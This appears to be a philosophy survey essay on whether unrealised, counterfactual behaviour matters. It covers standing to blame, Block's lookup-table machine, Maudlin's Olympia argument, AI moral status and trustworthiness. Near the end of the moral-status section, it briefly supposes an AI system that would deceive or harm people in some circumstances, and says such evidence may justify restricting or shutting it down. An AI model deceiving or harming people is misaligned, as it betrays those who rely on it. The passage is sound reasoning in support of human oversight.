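Todd discusses the last two readings. If we tell someone who cares about other people that he would have turned out callous after a childhood like the wrongdoer's, we suggest that it may be unfair to expect better of anyone with that childhood, but we say nothing about his present values. If we tell him that he would have done the same if he were as corrupt as the wrongdoer, he can agree and point out that he isn't that corrupt.

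Isserow's reading is the fairest of the four, because it tests people's present values without giving them the answers in advance. It also makes her pessimism hard to check, because she admits she can't describe the circumstance, since she is as unprepared for it as everyone else. We can only infer from how people behaved in other unexpected tests that we would probably fail this one.

Isserow requires the new test to reveal a lack of commitment to the same values, but it is also unclear how broadly to describe those values. Suppose an office worker would say nothing while a manager humiliated a colleague. Her silence might disqualify her from blaming a camp guard if the relevant value is "not letting someone in charge decide whom I hurt", but it doesn't affect her standing to blame him if the value is "not taking part in murder". With broad values, nearly everyone loses the standing to blame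 nearly everyone, while with narrow ones the Symmetry View has much milder results. Isserow anticipates the objection that our failures might not reveal a lack of commitment to sufficiently similar values. She answers that the problem also arises for smaller wrongs, such as ignoring a beggar, betraying a friend or lying to avoid an argument, where it is easier to see what a comparable test would be.

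Piovarchy adds that it matters how quickly the emigrant would have become a Nazi. If he would have willingly become one a day after missing his boat, his outrage the day after he lands in Argentina is hard to take seriously. But if he would have become one only gradually, as his values changed, his anger in Argentina honestly reflects the values he still has. Isserow means to consider only the flaws the emigrant already has, but Piovarchy thinks her description of him fits a gradual change better. Piovarchy therefore denies that his conclusion about Milgram's participants extends to the Nazis, because the participants obeyed within a single session, which gave their values little time to change.

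The same distinction applies to Peter. If he would steal the club's savings in the first week of a debt, he cares too little about them now, and his indignation with Colin looks insincere. If he would steal them only after two years of threatening letters, his values by then might be very different from the ones he has now.

### "Almost anyone would have done that"

People who face blame often say that almost anyone would have done what they did. Isserow argues that this usually isn't an appeal to the Symmetry View, though it seems to support that view because "almost anyone" includes the person blaming them. Sometimes they mean that doing right was too much to ask, and so they aren't to blame at all. They can also mean that doing right was extremely difficult, which is a reason to blame them less harshly. With a trivial offence, such as taking a pen home from the office, they may just mean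 that the matter isn't worth blaming anyone for.

None of these replies challenges anyone's standing, and none would help much in a case like Milgram's. Common wrongs can still be serious, and people could have refused the experimenter.

More pointed remarks, such as "*you* would have done that", are often about standing, but Isserow and Todd agree that the speaker usually has evidence in mind. If Colin says this to Peter, he may be remembering that Peter once laughed about fiddling the bar takings. On Isserow's view, Peter's laughter would make his blame hypocritical in the ordinary way. Everyday accusations mostly concern people who have already shown a lack of commitment, so they don't settle which view is correct.

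### Commitment that has shown itself

Isserow agrees with Todd that hypocritical blame involves a lack of commitment. She even agrees that what we would do in extreme circumstances reflects badly on our characters now. But she holds that a person's blame is hypocritical, in the way that removes standing, only if two things are true:

- the person has shown a lack of commitment to the values in question; and
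- the person still lacks that commitment.

The second condition allows people to regain their standing by reforming. The first doesn't require the blamer to have committed the same offence, or to have done anything outwardly. A man who routinely makes sexist remarks has no standing to blame his boss for denying a woman a promotion, even if he has never had a promotion to give. Planning a wrong, wishing someone harm and deliberately ignoring a wrong also count, but intrusive thoughts don't, because Isserow requires an act of will. By this standard, Sebastian certainly lacks standing and Samuel probably does too, so Todd's shopkeepers give us little reason to prefer his view to hers.

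Isserow tests her view on two girls, Molly and Naomi, who hear that a boy they regard as a nerd is going to invite one of them to the prom. In the first version, both decide to humiliate him. He happens to meet Molly first, she carries out the plan, and Naomi blames her. Naomi has no standing to blame her, because she had formed the same cruel intention. In the second version, neither girl thinks about it beforehand. Molly humiliates him on the spot, and Naomi would have done the same.

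Many people will think Naomi lacks standing in the second version too. Isserow suspects they picture her as a snob or a bully, who would have shown her cruelty many times already. Once we suppose that she has never felt any contempt for unpopular classmates, Isserow finds it much less clear that she lacks standing to blame Molly. Strong Actualists can make a similar reply about Xavier and Yves, and both replies have a similar weakness. The more firmly we rule out any sign of cruelty in Naomi, the harder it is to understand why she would humiliate the boy.

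In another of Isserow's examples, Amy has had an affair, and a stranger who can see other possible worlds tells her husband Adam that he also has one in the nearest world where he faces a similar temptation. Isserow thinks this might make Adam more forgiving, but that he may still blame Amy. The case is persuasive partly because Adam has turned down a chance to cheat in the past, which is actual evidence of commitment. People who agree with Isserow about Adam therefore need not agree with her about Peter, who has never turned down anything.

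Isserow admits that her view can seem peculiar, because if commitment is a matter of how a person is disposed to act, it is unclear why a lack of it should remove standing only once it has shown itself. She replies mainly that her account fits our reactions to particular cases and leaves most of us able to blame grave wrongdoers. Todd has no deeper explanation of his own condition on standing either, and suggests that it may be a basic moral fact.

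### A cost or a discovery

The Symmetry View would leave very few people with standing to blame. We could give up the view for that reason, or accept that most of us have less right to blame than we thought. Isserow says the choice may come down to philosophical taste.

Those who treat the result as a discovery can point out that we could still judge that Milgram's participants acted wrongly and were blameworthy. We would lose only the entitlement to resentment and indignation, and even that loss might not be decisive, since Fritz and Miller allow that blame can be appropriate without standing if silence would have dire consequences. It would also be unsurprising if people had overestimated their right to be indignant, since most of them probably overestimate how well they would have behaved.

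The result is harder to accept when the person blaming is the victim. Suppose the man in the next room had really received the shocks, but would also have obeyed the experimenter if he had swapped places with the person who shocked him. Piovarchy's argument seems to imply that he is not entitled to resent that person. Todd accepts something similar about the shopkeepers, but they want to steal, whereas this man has never wanted to hurt anyone.

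Isserow's view may disqualify more people from blaming than she hopes. She answers the worry that it lets too many people blame with a hunch that a lack of commitment usually shows in what people do. If she is right, most of those who lose standing on the Symmetry View also lose it on hers. Suppose 80 people in 100 lack the commitment needed to blame Milgram's participants, and nine in ten of them have shown this at some point, perhaps by going along with a bully at work. The Symmetry View then disqualifies 80 people, and her Asymmetry View disqualifies 72. Isserow could still say that each of those 72 has done something to deserve it. But she can't also claim that her view leaves most people free to blame, unless the hunch is wrong or such everyday failures don't count.

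Piovarchy's later paper offers a better way to decide between the views than counting how many people each one disqualifies. He argues that blame is useful because it is a costly signal. Blaming is unpleasant, risks retaliation and can end a beneficial relationship, so people seldom do it unless they care about the rule. Others can therefore learn from blame who will keep the rule and help enforce it. Someone who blames without being committed to the rule sends a false signal, and if enough people did so, blame would stop being informative. We may object to each case without proving that it does damage, just as a basketball referee penalises a foul that gained the player nothing.

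Piovarchy allows standing to rest on either actual or manifested commitment, but his explanation favours actual commitment, because a signal can mislead even if the sender has never let anyone down. The explanation also suggests that the comparable circumstances are those in which others might rely on the signal. When Peter rages about Colin, the members of his club may conclude that their savings are safe with him, and he could well fall into debt next year. His rage about the camp guards is different, because hardly anyone will ever depend on how he would have behaved in a camp.

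## Whether having a mind or moral status depends on unrealised behaviour

Nobody at either cricket club doubts that Peter and Colin have minds. A short conversation would convince anyone who did, because the doubter would assume that they could have answered other questions just as sensibly. On a dispositional analysis of mind, this readiness to answer is part of having a mind as well as evidence of it. Some critics argue that a thing could have all the right unrealised behaviour and still have no mind. Others doubt that behaviour which never happens could affect what anyone feels now.

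### A machine with every answer stored

The mathematician Alan Turing suggested testing whether a machine thinks by having a judge exchange typed messages with the machine and a person. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. But judges are easy to fool. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's 200-line program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words like "father" and asking about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

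Block therefore improves the test before attacking it. He defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than other people. His definition includes counterfactual behaviour, since the machine must be able to answer remarks that the judge never makes. Block asks for a capacity rather than a disposition because someone who is paralysed, or who wants to look stupid, may be intelligent without being disposed to reply sensibly.

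He then imagines a team of programmers with a huge grant and plenty of time. They list every conversation that people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine works like this:

1. The judge types a remark.
2. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with that remark, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
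3. The judge types another remark, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences.
4. It picks one of these, types the fourth sentence, and continues in the same way until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to everything the judge says, and would have done so whatever else he had said. But Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good joke, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block compares the machine to someone who plays brilliant moves against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, a trick he got from a comic book.

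If Block is right, no amount of correct behaviour, actual or counterfactual, is sufficient for intelligence, because how a system produces its replies also matters. Block would still accept that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He only needs to rule out systems that look up their replies in a stored list.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes, for the sake of argument, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful English sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, which fails if even an imaginary machine could meet it without being intelligent. His opponents could add that an intelligent system must avoid such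 an enormous search, but this would concede his point that intelligence depends on how a system works inside.

The size of the list matters more if we treat conversation as evidence. Since nobody can store every conversation, anything that talks sensibly for an hour on any subject is presumably doing more than looking up its answers. This is not conclusive, though, as Block suspects that a much smaller list with some tricks like Weizenbaum's might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and stops listening.

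*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The machine would answer some questions badly, such as what was in this morning's news, but Block points out that an intelligent castaway could not answer that either. He also extends the example to a robot with cameras for eyes. If the cameras can send only a finite number of different pictures, they can send only a finite number of series of pictures in a lifetime, so the programmers could in principle store a response to each.

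The one-hour limit is another behavioural defect. The machine has no replies left after an hour, so it may not respond sensibly in a suitable proportion of all the conversations it could face. Block answers that the programmers could make the list longer, and that people cannot talk forever either. After these changes, it is hard to find anything the robot would do wrong, so anyone who still thinks it has no mind must be objecting to how it works.

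### Why running a program takes more than the right steps

If how a system works matters to whether it has a mind, perhaps having a mind means running the right program. On a computational theory of mind, a person has a toothache because of the program their brain runs, and anything else that ran the same program in the same way would have one too. The theory needs an account of what it takes for a physical object to run a program, and it is hard to give one without mentioning what the object would do in circumstances that never arise.

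Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, uses a simple machine of Turing's to explain the difficulty. The machine is a wheel with three positions, which clicks to the next position every second unless someone has put the brake on. With the brake off, it might go through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3. The milometer in a car, over the same period, counts from 1 to 6. If we label the readings 1 and 4 "first position", 2 and 5 "second position", and 3 and 6 "third position", the milometer has gone through the same series of states as the wheel.

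In 1988, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the states of any ordinary physical object can be labelled as the steps of a program, because the object's detailed state keeps changing. So if going through the right series of states were enough to run a program, a rock would run every program that takes no input. If a computational theory of consciousness were also true, the rock might feel pain.

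The philosopher David Chalmers replies that the milometer and the rock lack the right counterfactual behaviour. If somebody had put the brake on, the wheel would have stopped, but the milometer would have gone on counting. A program specifies what happens next for each input the machine could receive, and an object runs the program only if it would have responded to the other inputs as specified. Chalmers calls a single unbranching series of states "a completely uninteresting kind of structure", which a clock and a dial can satisfy. On this account, the wheel's unrealised behaviour is part of what makes it count as running the program.

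### Maudlin's idle machinery

This answer creates a problem for consciousness. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that a computational theory cannot accept all three of these claims:

1. There is a program such that anything running it on a certain input has a certain experience, such as a toothache.
2. Nothing can have that experience unless it is carrying out some nontrivial computation.
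3. What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

The third claim implies that a nearby object that never interacts with the system cannot start or stop a toothache. Maudlin finds this hard to deny, because a toothache happens at a definite time and is complete while it lasts.

He begins with an imaginary machine called Klara, a huge piece of clockwork that runs the program supposed to produce the toothache. Instead of a paper tape, it has a row of water troughs, which it reads, fills and drains as the program requires. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. We know which troughs are full at the start, so we can work out every step the machine will take.

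Maudlin uses this knowledge to build a simpler machine. He rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them, and if she returns to a trough, he puts a second one in the later place and joins the two with a pipe. A mechanical arm then moves along the row, filling and draining the troughs exactly as Klara would. But the arm would do the same whatever the troughs contained. The machine is therefore not running the program, so by the second claim it has no toothache.

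Maudlin supplies the missing counterfactuals by adding a float to each trough and chaining it to a spare copy of Klara. A wooden block jams the copy's gears in the state Klara would have reached by that point. If a trough has unexpected contents, its float pulls out the block and that copy takes over from the arm. The complete machine, called Olympia, would therefore respond correctly to any contents. But when the troughs contain what Maudlin expects, none of the floats moves, and the chains and spare copies do nothing.

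| Machine | Activity when the troughs are as expected | Would other contents get the right response? | Toothache on the computational theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klara | Clockwork turns as she works on the troughs | Yes | Yes |
| Arm alone | Arm moves along the row | No | No |
| Olympia | Arm moves along the row | Yes | Yes |
| Olympia with her spare copies jammed for good | Arm moves along the row | No | No |

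The last three machines do the same things for the same length of time, yet the theory implies that only one of them is in pain. To produce the fourth machine, Maudlin hangs a second piece of metal between the gears of each spare copy, where it doesn't touch them. The gears never turn, but the metal would stop them if they did. Maudlin also imagines the chains slowly rusting until they are too weak to pull out the blocks. The theory implies that the toothache then vanishes, although nothing has pulled on the chains.

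Maudlin uses the example of a pinball table to answer a defender of the theory who might say that the activity is different because the counterfactuals are different. If we remove some pins that the ball never goes near, the ball takes exactly the same path for exactly the same reasons, even though removing them changes the path it would have taken on some other launches.

The other option is to give up the third claim. Maudlin thinks this would conflict with what we know about brains. Suppose two recordings of someone's brain show the same neurons firing in the same pattern, but a connection that neither pattern used was cut between the recordings. Scientists would surely infer that the person had the same experience both times, while the computational theory leaves room for doubt. This example is less damaging to the theory than Olympia, because Olympia's arm runs no complicated program,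 whereas a brain that has lost one connection still does, and more than one program might produce the same experience.

Maudlin finds it much more plausible that intelligence depends on dispositions than that pain does. Peter's intelligence depends partly on what he could work out if he tried, even while he is asleep, but a toothache he would have if he bit on a toffee does not hurt him now. Maudlin doubts that this saves a computational theory of intelligence, though, because people also use their intelligence in particular acts. On such a theory, Olympia would solve a problem intelligently with the extra metal out of the way but stupidly with it in place, even though she would write down the same solution in the same way.

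### Deleting what a robot never uses

Bishop uses a well-known argument by Chalmers against him. Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips one at a time while keeping the brain's organisation the same. The person would go on saying that the apple in front of him was bright red. It would be very strange if the person's experience faded without his noticing while his brain kept the same organisation, so Chalmers concludes that the experience would survive.

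In Bishop's version, a robot looks at a red square and repeatedly reports its colour. Its program has many branches, but the square never changes, so the robot uses only one path through them. We delete the unused branches one by one. The final robot can follow only that path, though it does everything the first one did. If the first robot saw bright red and the last sees nothing, its experience must have changed during the deletions, even though each one removed only instructions the robot was never going to follow.

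Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that the two robots have the same experience. But a rock could go through a series of states that we can label as those of the last robot. So if running a program is enough for experience, rocks have experiences too. Bishop takes this to show that the computational theory is false.

Chalmers objects that the last robot, unlike the first, is not sensitive to its input. Bishop replies by imagining a camera fault that makes the first robot's image store hold a picture of a red square whatever is in front of it. The robot no longer responds to the world, but its program and data are the same as before, so Bishop argues that its experience should be the same too.

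This isn't enough to establish Bishop's conclusion. The robot with the broken camera would still respond differently if its image store held a picture of a blue circle, so its program has kept its counterfactual structure. The clockwork robot would say "red" even then. Chalmers can therefore agree that losing input from the outside world makes no difference to experience, and still hold that losing the program's unused branches does make a difference. But he must still accept the original odd result that deleting something the robot never uses could dim its visual experience.

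### Dispositions in the working parts

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep both the computational theory and the idea that experience depends on activity. The two appear to conflict because experience seems to depend on what a system does, and computation on how it is built, including parts that do nothing. Klein proposes that the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it. On this view, no extra structure is necessary, and a system can run a program on some possible inputs without being able to run it on all of them.

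Turing's wheel shows why this might help. The wheel would stop if someone applied the brake, and that is a fact about the wheel itself, which doesn't depend on a second wheel waiting to take over. Sugar is likewise soluble because of what it is made of, not because of anything next to it. If only dispositions like these count, counterfactuals still matter, but Olympia's spare copies and the metal between their gears do not.

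Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that Klein's proposal does not save such theories from Maudlin's and Bishop's objections. One difficulty is how many inputs a system must be able to handle to qualify. If one is enough, the clockwork robot qualifies, and perhaps the rock does too. If more than one is required, Bishop can delete the robot's unused responses until it falls below the minimum. It would then no longer qualify, even though it had lost only responses it never used.

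Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, thinks Maudlin goes wrong earlier, by misconceiving the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. Maudlin's opponents also can't answer him just by showing that rocks do not run programs. Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin assumes the right counterfactual requirements rule out such cases. Maudlin's argument is about what follows from those requirements.

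Different mental properties probably depend on unrealised behaviour to different degrees. What a person knows or wants plausibly consists partly in what they are ready to do. But a person's readiness to call the dentist about a toothache seems more like a sign of the pain than a part of it.

### Beings that could have been persons

Philosophers often use "person" for a self-aware being that can reason and plan for the future. Suppose that Tess suffers brain damage at birth and will never have a richer mental life than a dog's. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that if Tess and a dog have similar interests, those interests deserve equal weight, and that favouring Tess because she is human is a prejudice like racism.

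Shelly Kagan suggests another reason for favouring her in *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016). Tess is not a person and never will be, but she could have been one if her birth had gone better. Kagan calls such a being a modal person. He thinks being a modal person can give Tess a higher moral status than the dog's, though not necessarily as high as an actual person's.

This appeal to possibility is much bolder than any we need for judging Peter. He already has a readiness to steal, which debt would bring out. Tess has no hidden ability to reason, and would have had one only if her life had gone differently from the start.

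It is hard to see how this possibility benefits Tess now. If she had been a person, she might have wanted to be a vet, but she never had that wish, so we cannot frustrate it. We have to take into account that she can feel pain and enjoy company, but the dog can too. In a reply to Kagan, David DeGrazia compares modal persons to a football kicker who gets no points for a field goal he might have scored but missed, however close he came.

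DeGrazia also compares two infants with the same severe impairment, caused by an injury in one and by genes in the other. If someone with very different genes would have been a different individual, only the first infant could have been a person. It seems wrong to give her a higher status when the two have the same mental lives. And if scientists learned how to turn dogs into persons by genetic enhancement, ordinary dogs would also count as modal persons, without any change in the dogs themselves.

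Someone who agrees with Kagan could reply that Tess, unlike the dog, has lost something of enormous value. This may well be a reason to do more for her, but a misfortune can give someone a claim to help without raising their moral status. A pianist who loses a hand has also suffered a great loss, and we don't think his headaches now matter more than other people's.

### Whether the comparison includes what nobody has seen

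The philosopher John Danaher starts instead from how a robot actually behaves. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), he argues that if a robot behaves in roughly the same ways as a being we agree has significant moral status, we should give the robot that status too. He calls this ethical behaviourism. It is a claim about evidence, so Danaher can accept that what ultimately matters is whether the robot can suffer, but he argues that we have to rely on behaviour to find out, as we do with one another.

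Block's robot is an awkward case for this view because it would behave like a person in every situation, yet it only looks up its responses in a list. Danaher could say that we should treat the robot well until we know how it works. That seems reasonable, but once somebody opens the robot and finds the list, its behaviour is no longer our only evidence.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza rely on a more general principle in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). Their argument goes roughly like this:

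1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, there must be some relevant difference between them.
2. There could be AI systems that do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect.
3. So there could be AI systems that deserve the same degree of moral consideration as human beings.

Schwitzgebel and Garza think that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant to moral status, so an AI system could not be denied that status just because it is made of silicon or because somebody designed it. Their argument is about possible systems and leaves open whether any existing system is like us in these respects.

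Suppose that two kitchen robots each touch a hot pan, pull back and say "That hurt." The first has detected the damage and would also have protected its hand from a knife or a slammed door. The second was playing a recording on a timer, which happened to start at the right moment. The robots behaved the same way here, but they would have behaved very differently in other circumstances, and that is good evidence of a psychological difference between them.

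Whether unrealised behaviour is more than evidence of moral status depends on what that status requires. If it requires being able to feel pain, Maudlin's argument gives us a reason to treat unrealised behaviour only as evidence. If it requires having aims and plans, the behaviour may be part of what matters. For example, a robot that wouldn't try the other tap when the first ran dry can hardly be said to want to finish the washing-up.

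The comparison must also include more than what is happening now. Under a general anaesthetic, Peter feels nothing and does nothing, but a surgeon can still wrong him. The obvious explanation is that he still has wishes and abilities, which will be apparent again when he wakes up. Unlike the life Tess might have had, these belong to him during the operation.

### Behavioural evidence about AI systems

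Researchers who ask whether current AI systems are conscious face a problem like the one with the kitchen robots. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings. Jonathan Birch argues in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) that this makes it very difficult to use a model's expressions of feeling as evidence that it is conscious. The model may produce them because they were common in its training data, whether or not it feels anything.

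More conversation alone would not solve this, because a good enough imitation would also give the right answers to the questions we haven't asked. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues therefore propose looking inside the systems for indicators derived from scientific theories of consciousness. One theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when a limited "workspace" makes it available to many parts of the system at once, so researchers can check whether an AI system has something like this workspace. The results are only as reliable as the theories, and many of these assume that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which Maudlin and Bishop deny.

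Another approach is to change something inside a model and see whether its reports about itself change too. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He identified the pattern of internal activity that went with a concept, added it while the model was doing something else, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the most effective settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

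This is better evidence than a fluent description of an inner life, because it tests whether the model would have reported something different if its internal state had been different. A system that merely repeated what people usually say about their thoughts should not pass. But a thermostat's display also depends on its internal state, and Lindsey does not claim that his results show consciousness. The model also failed most of the time, so it would be wrong to assume that its other reports about itself are accurate.

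### Being wronged and being good

None of these views makes moral status depend on behaving well. Peter would steal from the club if he were in debt, but he can still feel pain and make plans, so it is still possible to wrong him. The same is true of Nagel's emigrant, however he would have behaved in a camp. Babies and dogs also have moral status, though neither can be honest or dishonest.

A contract theorist might disagree. If moral duties come from an agreement that everyone benefits from keeping, it is unclear what we owe to someone who would break it whenever doing so benefited them. But this would make Peter's status depend on the size of his overdraft, and it would be hard to explain our duties to babies, who cannot keep agreements. More plausibly, people who break the rules lose particular protections. We may lock up a thief but not torture him, and Peter has done nothing to lose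 even his protection against being locked up.

What an agent would do in other circumstances can still affect how others should treat it. If a guard dog would attack any child who came into the yard, its owner should keep it behind a fence, but he should also feed it. Likewise, evidence that an AI system would deceive or harm people in some circumstances may justify restricting it or switching it off. But such evidence is not evidence that the system has no interests, and it might even be weak evidence that the system has some, if the best explanation of the harmful behaviour is that the system has aims of its own.

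## Trustworthiness and tendencies that are held in check

Like the dog owner deciding about the fence, the cricket club's committee has to decide whether to leave Peter in charge of the savings. He has never stolen anything, but he may fall into debt next year. Whether he is currently trustworthy depends on what trustworthiness is, which is no more settled than what trust is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, philosophers disagree substantially about what trust is and which norms apply to it.

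### Interests, commitments and obligations

The political scientist Russell Hardin explained trust as "encapsulated interest". Roughly, Peter is trustworthy towards the club if he has reasons of his own to take its interests seriously, usually because he wants his relationship with the members to continue. He has such reasons now, since most of his friends play cricket. If he needed £8,000 to save his house, those reasons might not be enough. On Hardin's account, whether a person would be trustworthy in untested circumstances depends on whether their incentives would still hold.

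This seems too hard on people like Maud. Suppose she is emigrating on Friday and doesn't expect to see anyone from the club again. On Thursday she has little of the kind of reason Hardin describes to leave the savings alone. She would leave them alone anyway, and most of us would call her trustworthy because of that.

The philosopher Katherine Hawley based trustworthiness on commitments instead. Metapsychology's review of her 2019 book, *How To Be Trustworthy*, quotes her view that "to be trustworthy is to live up to one's commitments". In one of her examples, your colleague John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You can rely on him to bring them and be disappointed when he doesn't, but he never committed to feeding you, so you have no right to feel betrayed.

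On Hawley's account, trustworthy people must not take on more commitments than they can manage, but it does not matter why they keep them. This is a problem for Peter even before he is in debt, because by becoming treasurer he committed himself to keeping the savings safe in bad years as well as good ones, and he could not do it in a bad one. Oddly, he could solve the problem by promising less. If he told the committee that he would look after the money only while he was solvent, he would not be making a commitment he was going to break.

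Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend the view that trustworthiness is a disposition to live up to one's obligations. Peter can't escape these by promising less, because he ought not to steal whatever he has promised. Their account also brings in untested circumstances directly, because it is about a disposition. They define the highest degree of trustworthiness like this:

x is maximally trustworthy to do A if and only if x has a maximally strong disposition to meet its obligations to do A.

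Hardly anyone is that trustworthy, so when we call someone trustworthy we mean that they come close enough for our purposes. The context determines which obligations are relevant and how strong the disposition to meet them has to be. A club treasurer's obligations might include paying the bills, keeping the books and guarding the savings. Peter is excellent at the first two. The members may be correct in calling him a trustworthy treasurer while the club has only £300, but the same words may be false once it inherits £40,000, although Peter hasn't changed.

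Another philosopher, Dong-yong Choi, objects that someone who would do more than their duty is more trustworthy than someone who would do only their duty. Kelp and Simion reply by comparing two nurseries with identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker at the end of the week. Parents may reasonably prefer the nursery that gives stickers, but both seem equally trustworthy. Similarly, if Maud would lend the club her own money in a crisis, she might be more generous than a treasurer who wouldn't, but no more trustworthy.

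### What a machine ought to do

Many philosophers think a trustworthy person must have goodwill towards those who trust them, or a good character. AI systems may have neither. Kelp and Simion think AI systems can still be trustworthy, because they have functions, and a thing's function determines what it ought to do. A heart, for instance, ought to pump blood even though it doesn't care about anyone.

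A machine can get a function from its designer's intentions or from the history of its kind. Knives, for example, have the function of cutting because people keep making them to cut things. If the two functions conflict, the one from history takes priority. If a designer intentionally leaves common tumours out of a system for diagnosing cancer, the system works as intended, but hospitals use such systems because they find tumours. It therefore fails to do something it ought to do, and is less trustworthy than a system that finds common tumours too.

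Dong-yong Choi doubts that having a function creates an obligation to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion answer that a thing ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions. A satnav that nobody installs in a car guides no one, but it has not failed to meet any obligation.

This reply builds something like the relevant-similarity restriction into the account. We can sensibly ignore how a cancer-detection system would classify a holiday photograph. But suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the system misses half the tumours in its sharper images. If only the old scanner counts as normal, the system still qualifies as trustworthy while patients go undiagnosed. If the new scanner counts too, we need a reason to include it, and the history of such systems may not provide one. The patients' needs do, but then the system's purpose, rather than its history, determines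 which conditions count.

### The recommender and the gang member

The philosopher J. Adam Carter argues that the account faces a dilemma. Some AI systems, such as those that diagnose cancer, have the function of representing the world accurately. Others have different functions, such as producing useful code (AlphaCode) or keeping people watching (YouTube's recommender system).

If only the function of representing things accurately creates the relevant obligations, the account is too restrictive, because AlphaCode and most other AI systems cannot qualify as trustworthy. If every function creates these obligations, the recommender could be maximally trustworthy while promoting conspiracy theories, as long as people kept watching.

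Rune Nyrup raises a similar objection by comparing two recommender systems. The first system's only function is to keep people watching, which it does perfectly. The second has the additional function of reducing political polarisation, but reduces it only slightly. On Kelp and Simion's account, the first seems more trustworthy because it fulfils all its functions, but surely even a small reduction in polarisation should count in the second's favour.

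Nyrup proposes a "modest anthropocentrism", on which an AI system's obligations come from the norms that *should* govern its role in a social practice, taking into account how the system changes that practice. For example, patients need someone to explain their diagnosis. If their doctors can do this, an AI system that diagnoses cancer does not have to. But if doctors rely on the system so heavily that they no longer understand their patients' cases, the system acquires an obligation to explain itself. Nyrup supposes only that the system has taken over part of a role that used to belong to people, not that it is conscious or morally responsible.

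In reply, Kelp and Simion accept that every function counts. They say the recommender may be perfectly trustworthy at keeping people watching without being trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, which is not one of its functions. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member, who promptly carries out a murder when the boss orders one. In their view, we morally ought not to employ such a person, and we may likewise be morally required to modify the recommender or stop using it, but these requirements apply to us, not to the recommender. They also object that Nyrup's view would subject factory machinery to moral norms just because it does work that people used to do.

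The comparison with the gang member is less helpful than it looks, because he is trustworthy only to the gang, and his victims would be foolish to trust him. The recommender may be just as trustworthy to the company that sells the advertisements, but a viewer who wants to understand vaccines needs to know whether she can trust it to inform her. Kelp and Simion can answer that it is not trustworthy for that purpose. Their answer is consistent, but it means we learn little from hearing that an AI system is trustworthy until we know what someone is trusting it to do and whose interests it serves.

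### Security or good odds

All these accounts leave open why we should care about someone's conduct in circumstances that will probably never arise. Pettit's three constraints limit which circumstances count, but do not require them to be likely. He thinks we want different things from nature and from one another. We want good odds against a virus, and a vaccine improves them. When a benefit depends on someone else's will, we also want it to be secure, so that they would provide it whatever whim, weakness or grudge came over them. This is why people value the law's protection even when their neighbours are kind. Honesty gives similar protection, because an honest person does not keep calculating whether telling the truth is still to their advantage.

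Benjamin Ferguson questions whether robustness makes us less vulnerable, and denies that we value it for this reason. He points out that a wish for protection can't explain why people value loving others as well as being loved. He argues that we value robustness because it makes us more likely to enjoy a certain kind of benefit.

The two accounts can rank people differently. Suppose the club has £5,000 and must choose between Harriet and Neil as treasurer for next year. Harriet would steal the money only if she owed more than £10,000. Neil would steal it if he owed more than £1,000, but his rich sister pays most of his bills.

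| | Harriet | Neil |
|---|---|---|
| Debts that would not make them steal | Up to £10,000 | Up to £1,000 |
| Chance of a larger debt next year | 4% | 1% |
| Chance that the savings are safe | 96% | 99% |
| Expected loss | £200 | £50 |

If security matters most, the club should choose Harriet, because she could withstand any debt that Neil could, and many that he could not. If the club wants the best chance of keeping its savings, it should choose Neil.

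Ferguson could avoid this result by being more specific about the benefit. He thinks we want acts of friendship from a friend, rather than mere favours. The club might likewise want a treasurer who leaves the money alone out of honesty. If Neil leaves it alone only because he doesn't need it, the club's savings are safe but it gets little honesty from him, so Ferguson, too, can prefer Harriet. Pettit welcomes this move because he thinks it brings Ferguson's view close to his own. He adds that he never meant to explain why we value love or honesty, only why unlikely circumstances matter to us when we do.

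Neil is the safer person to rely on next year, so the committee might sensibly pick him for that year. But Harriet is more trustworthy, because Neil's low risk depends on his sister paying his bills. If she stopped and his chance of owing more than £1,000 rose to 20%, the expected loss would be £1,000, although his character would be the same as before.

### Wires, poisons and styrofoam

The committee could also protect the savings by arranging for something to stop Neil from stealing. Whether this would make him trustworthy or only harmless depends on whether he would still be disposed to steal. Philosophers have studied similar cases involving wires and poisons because they are the best-known exceptions to the simple conditional analysis, which defines a disposition by what would happen under the right conditions.

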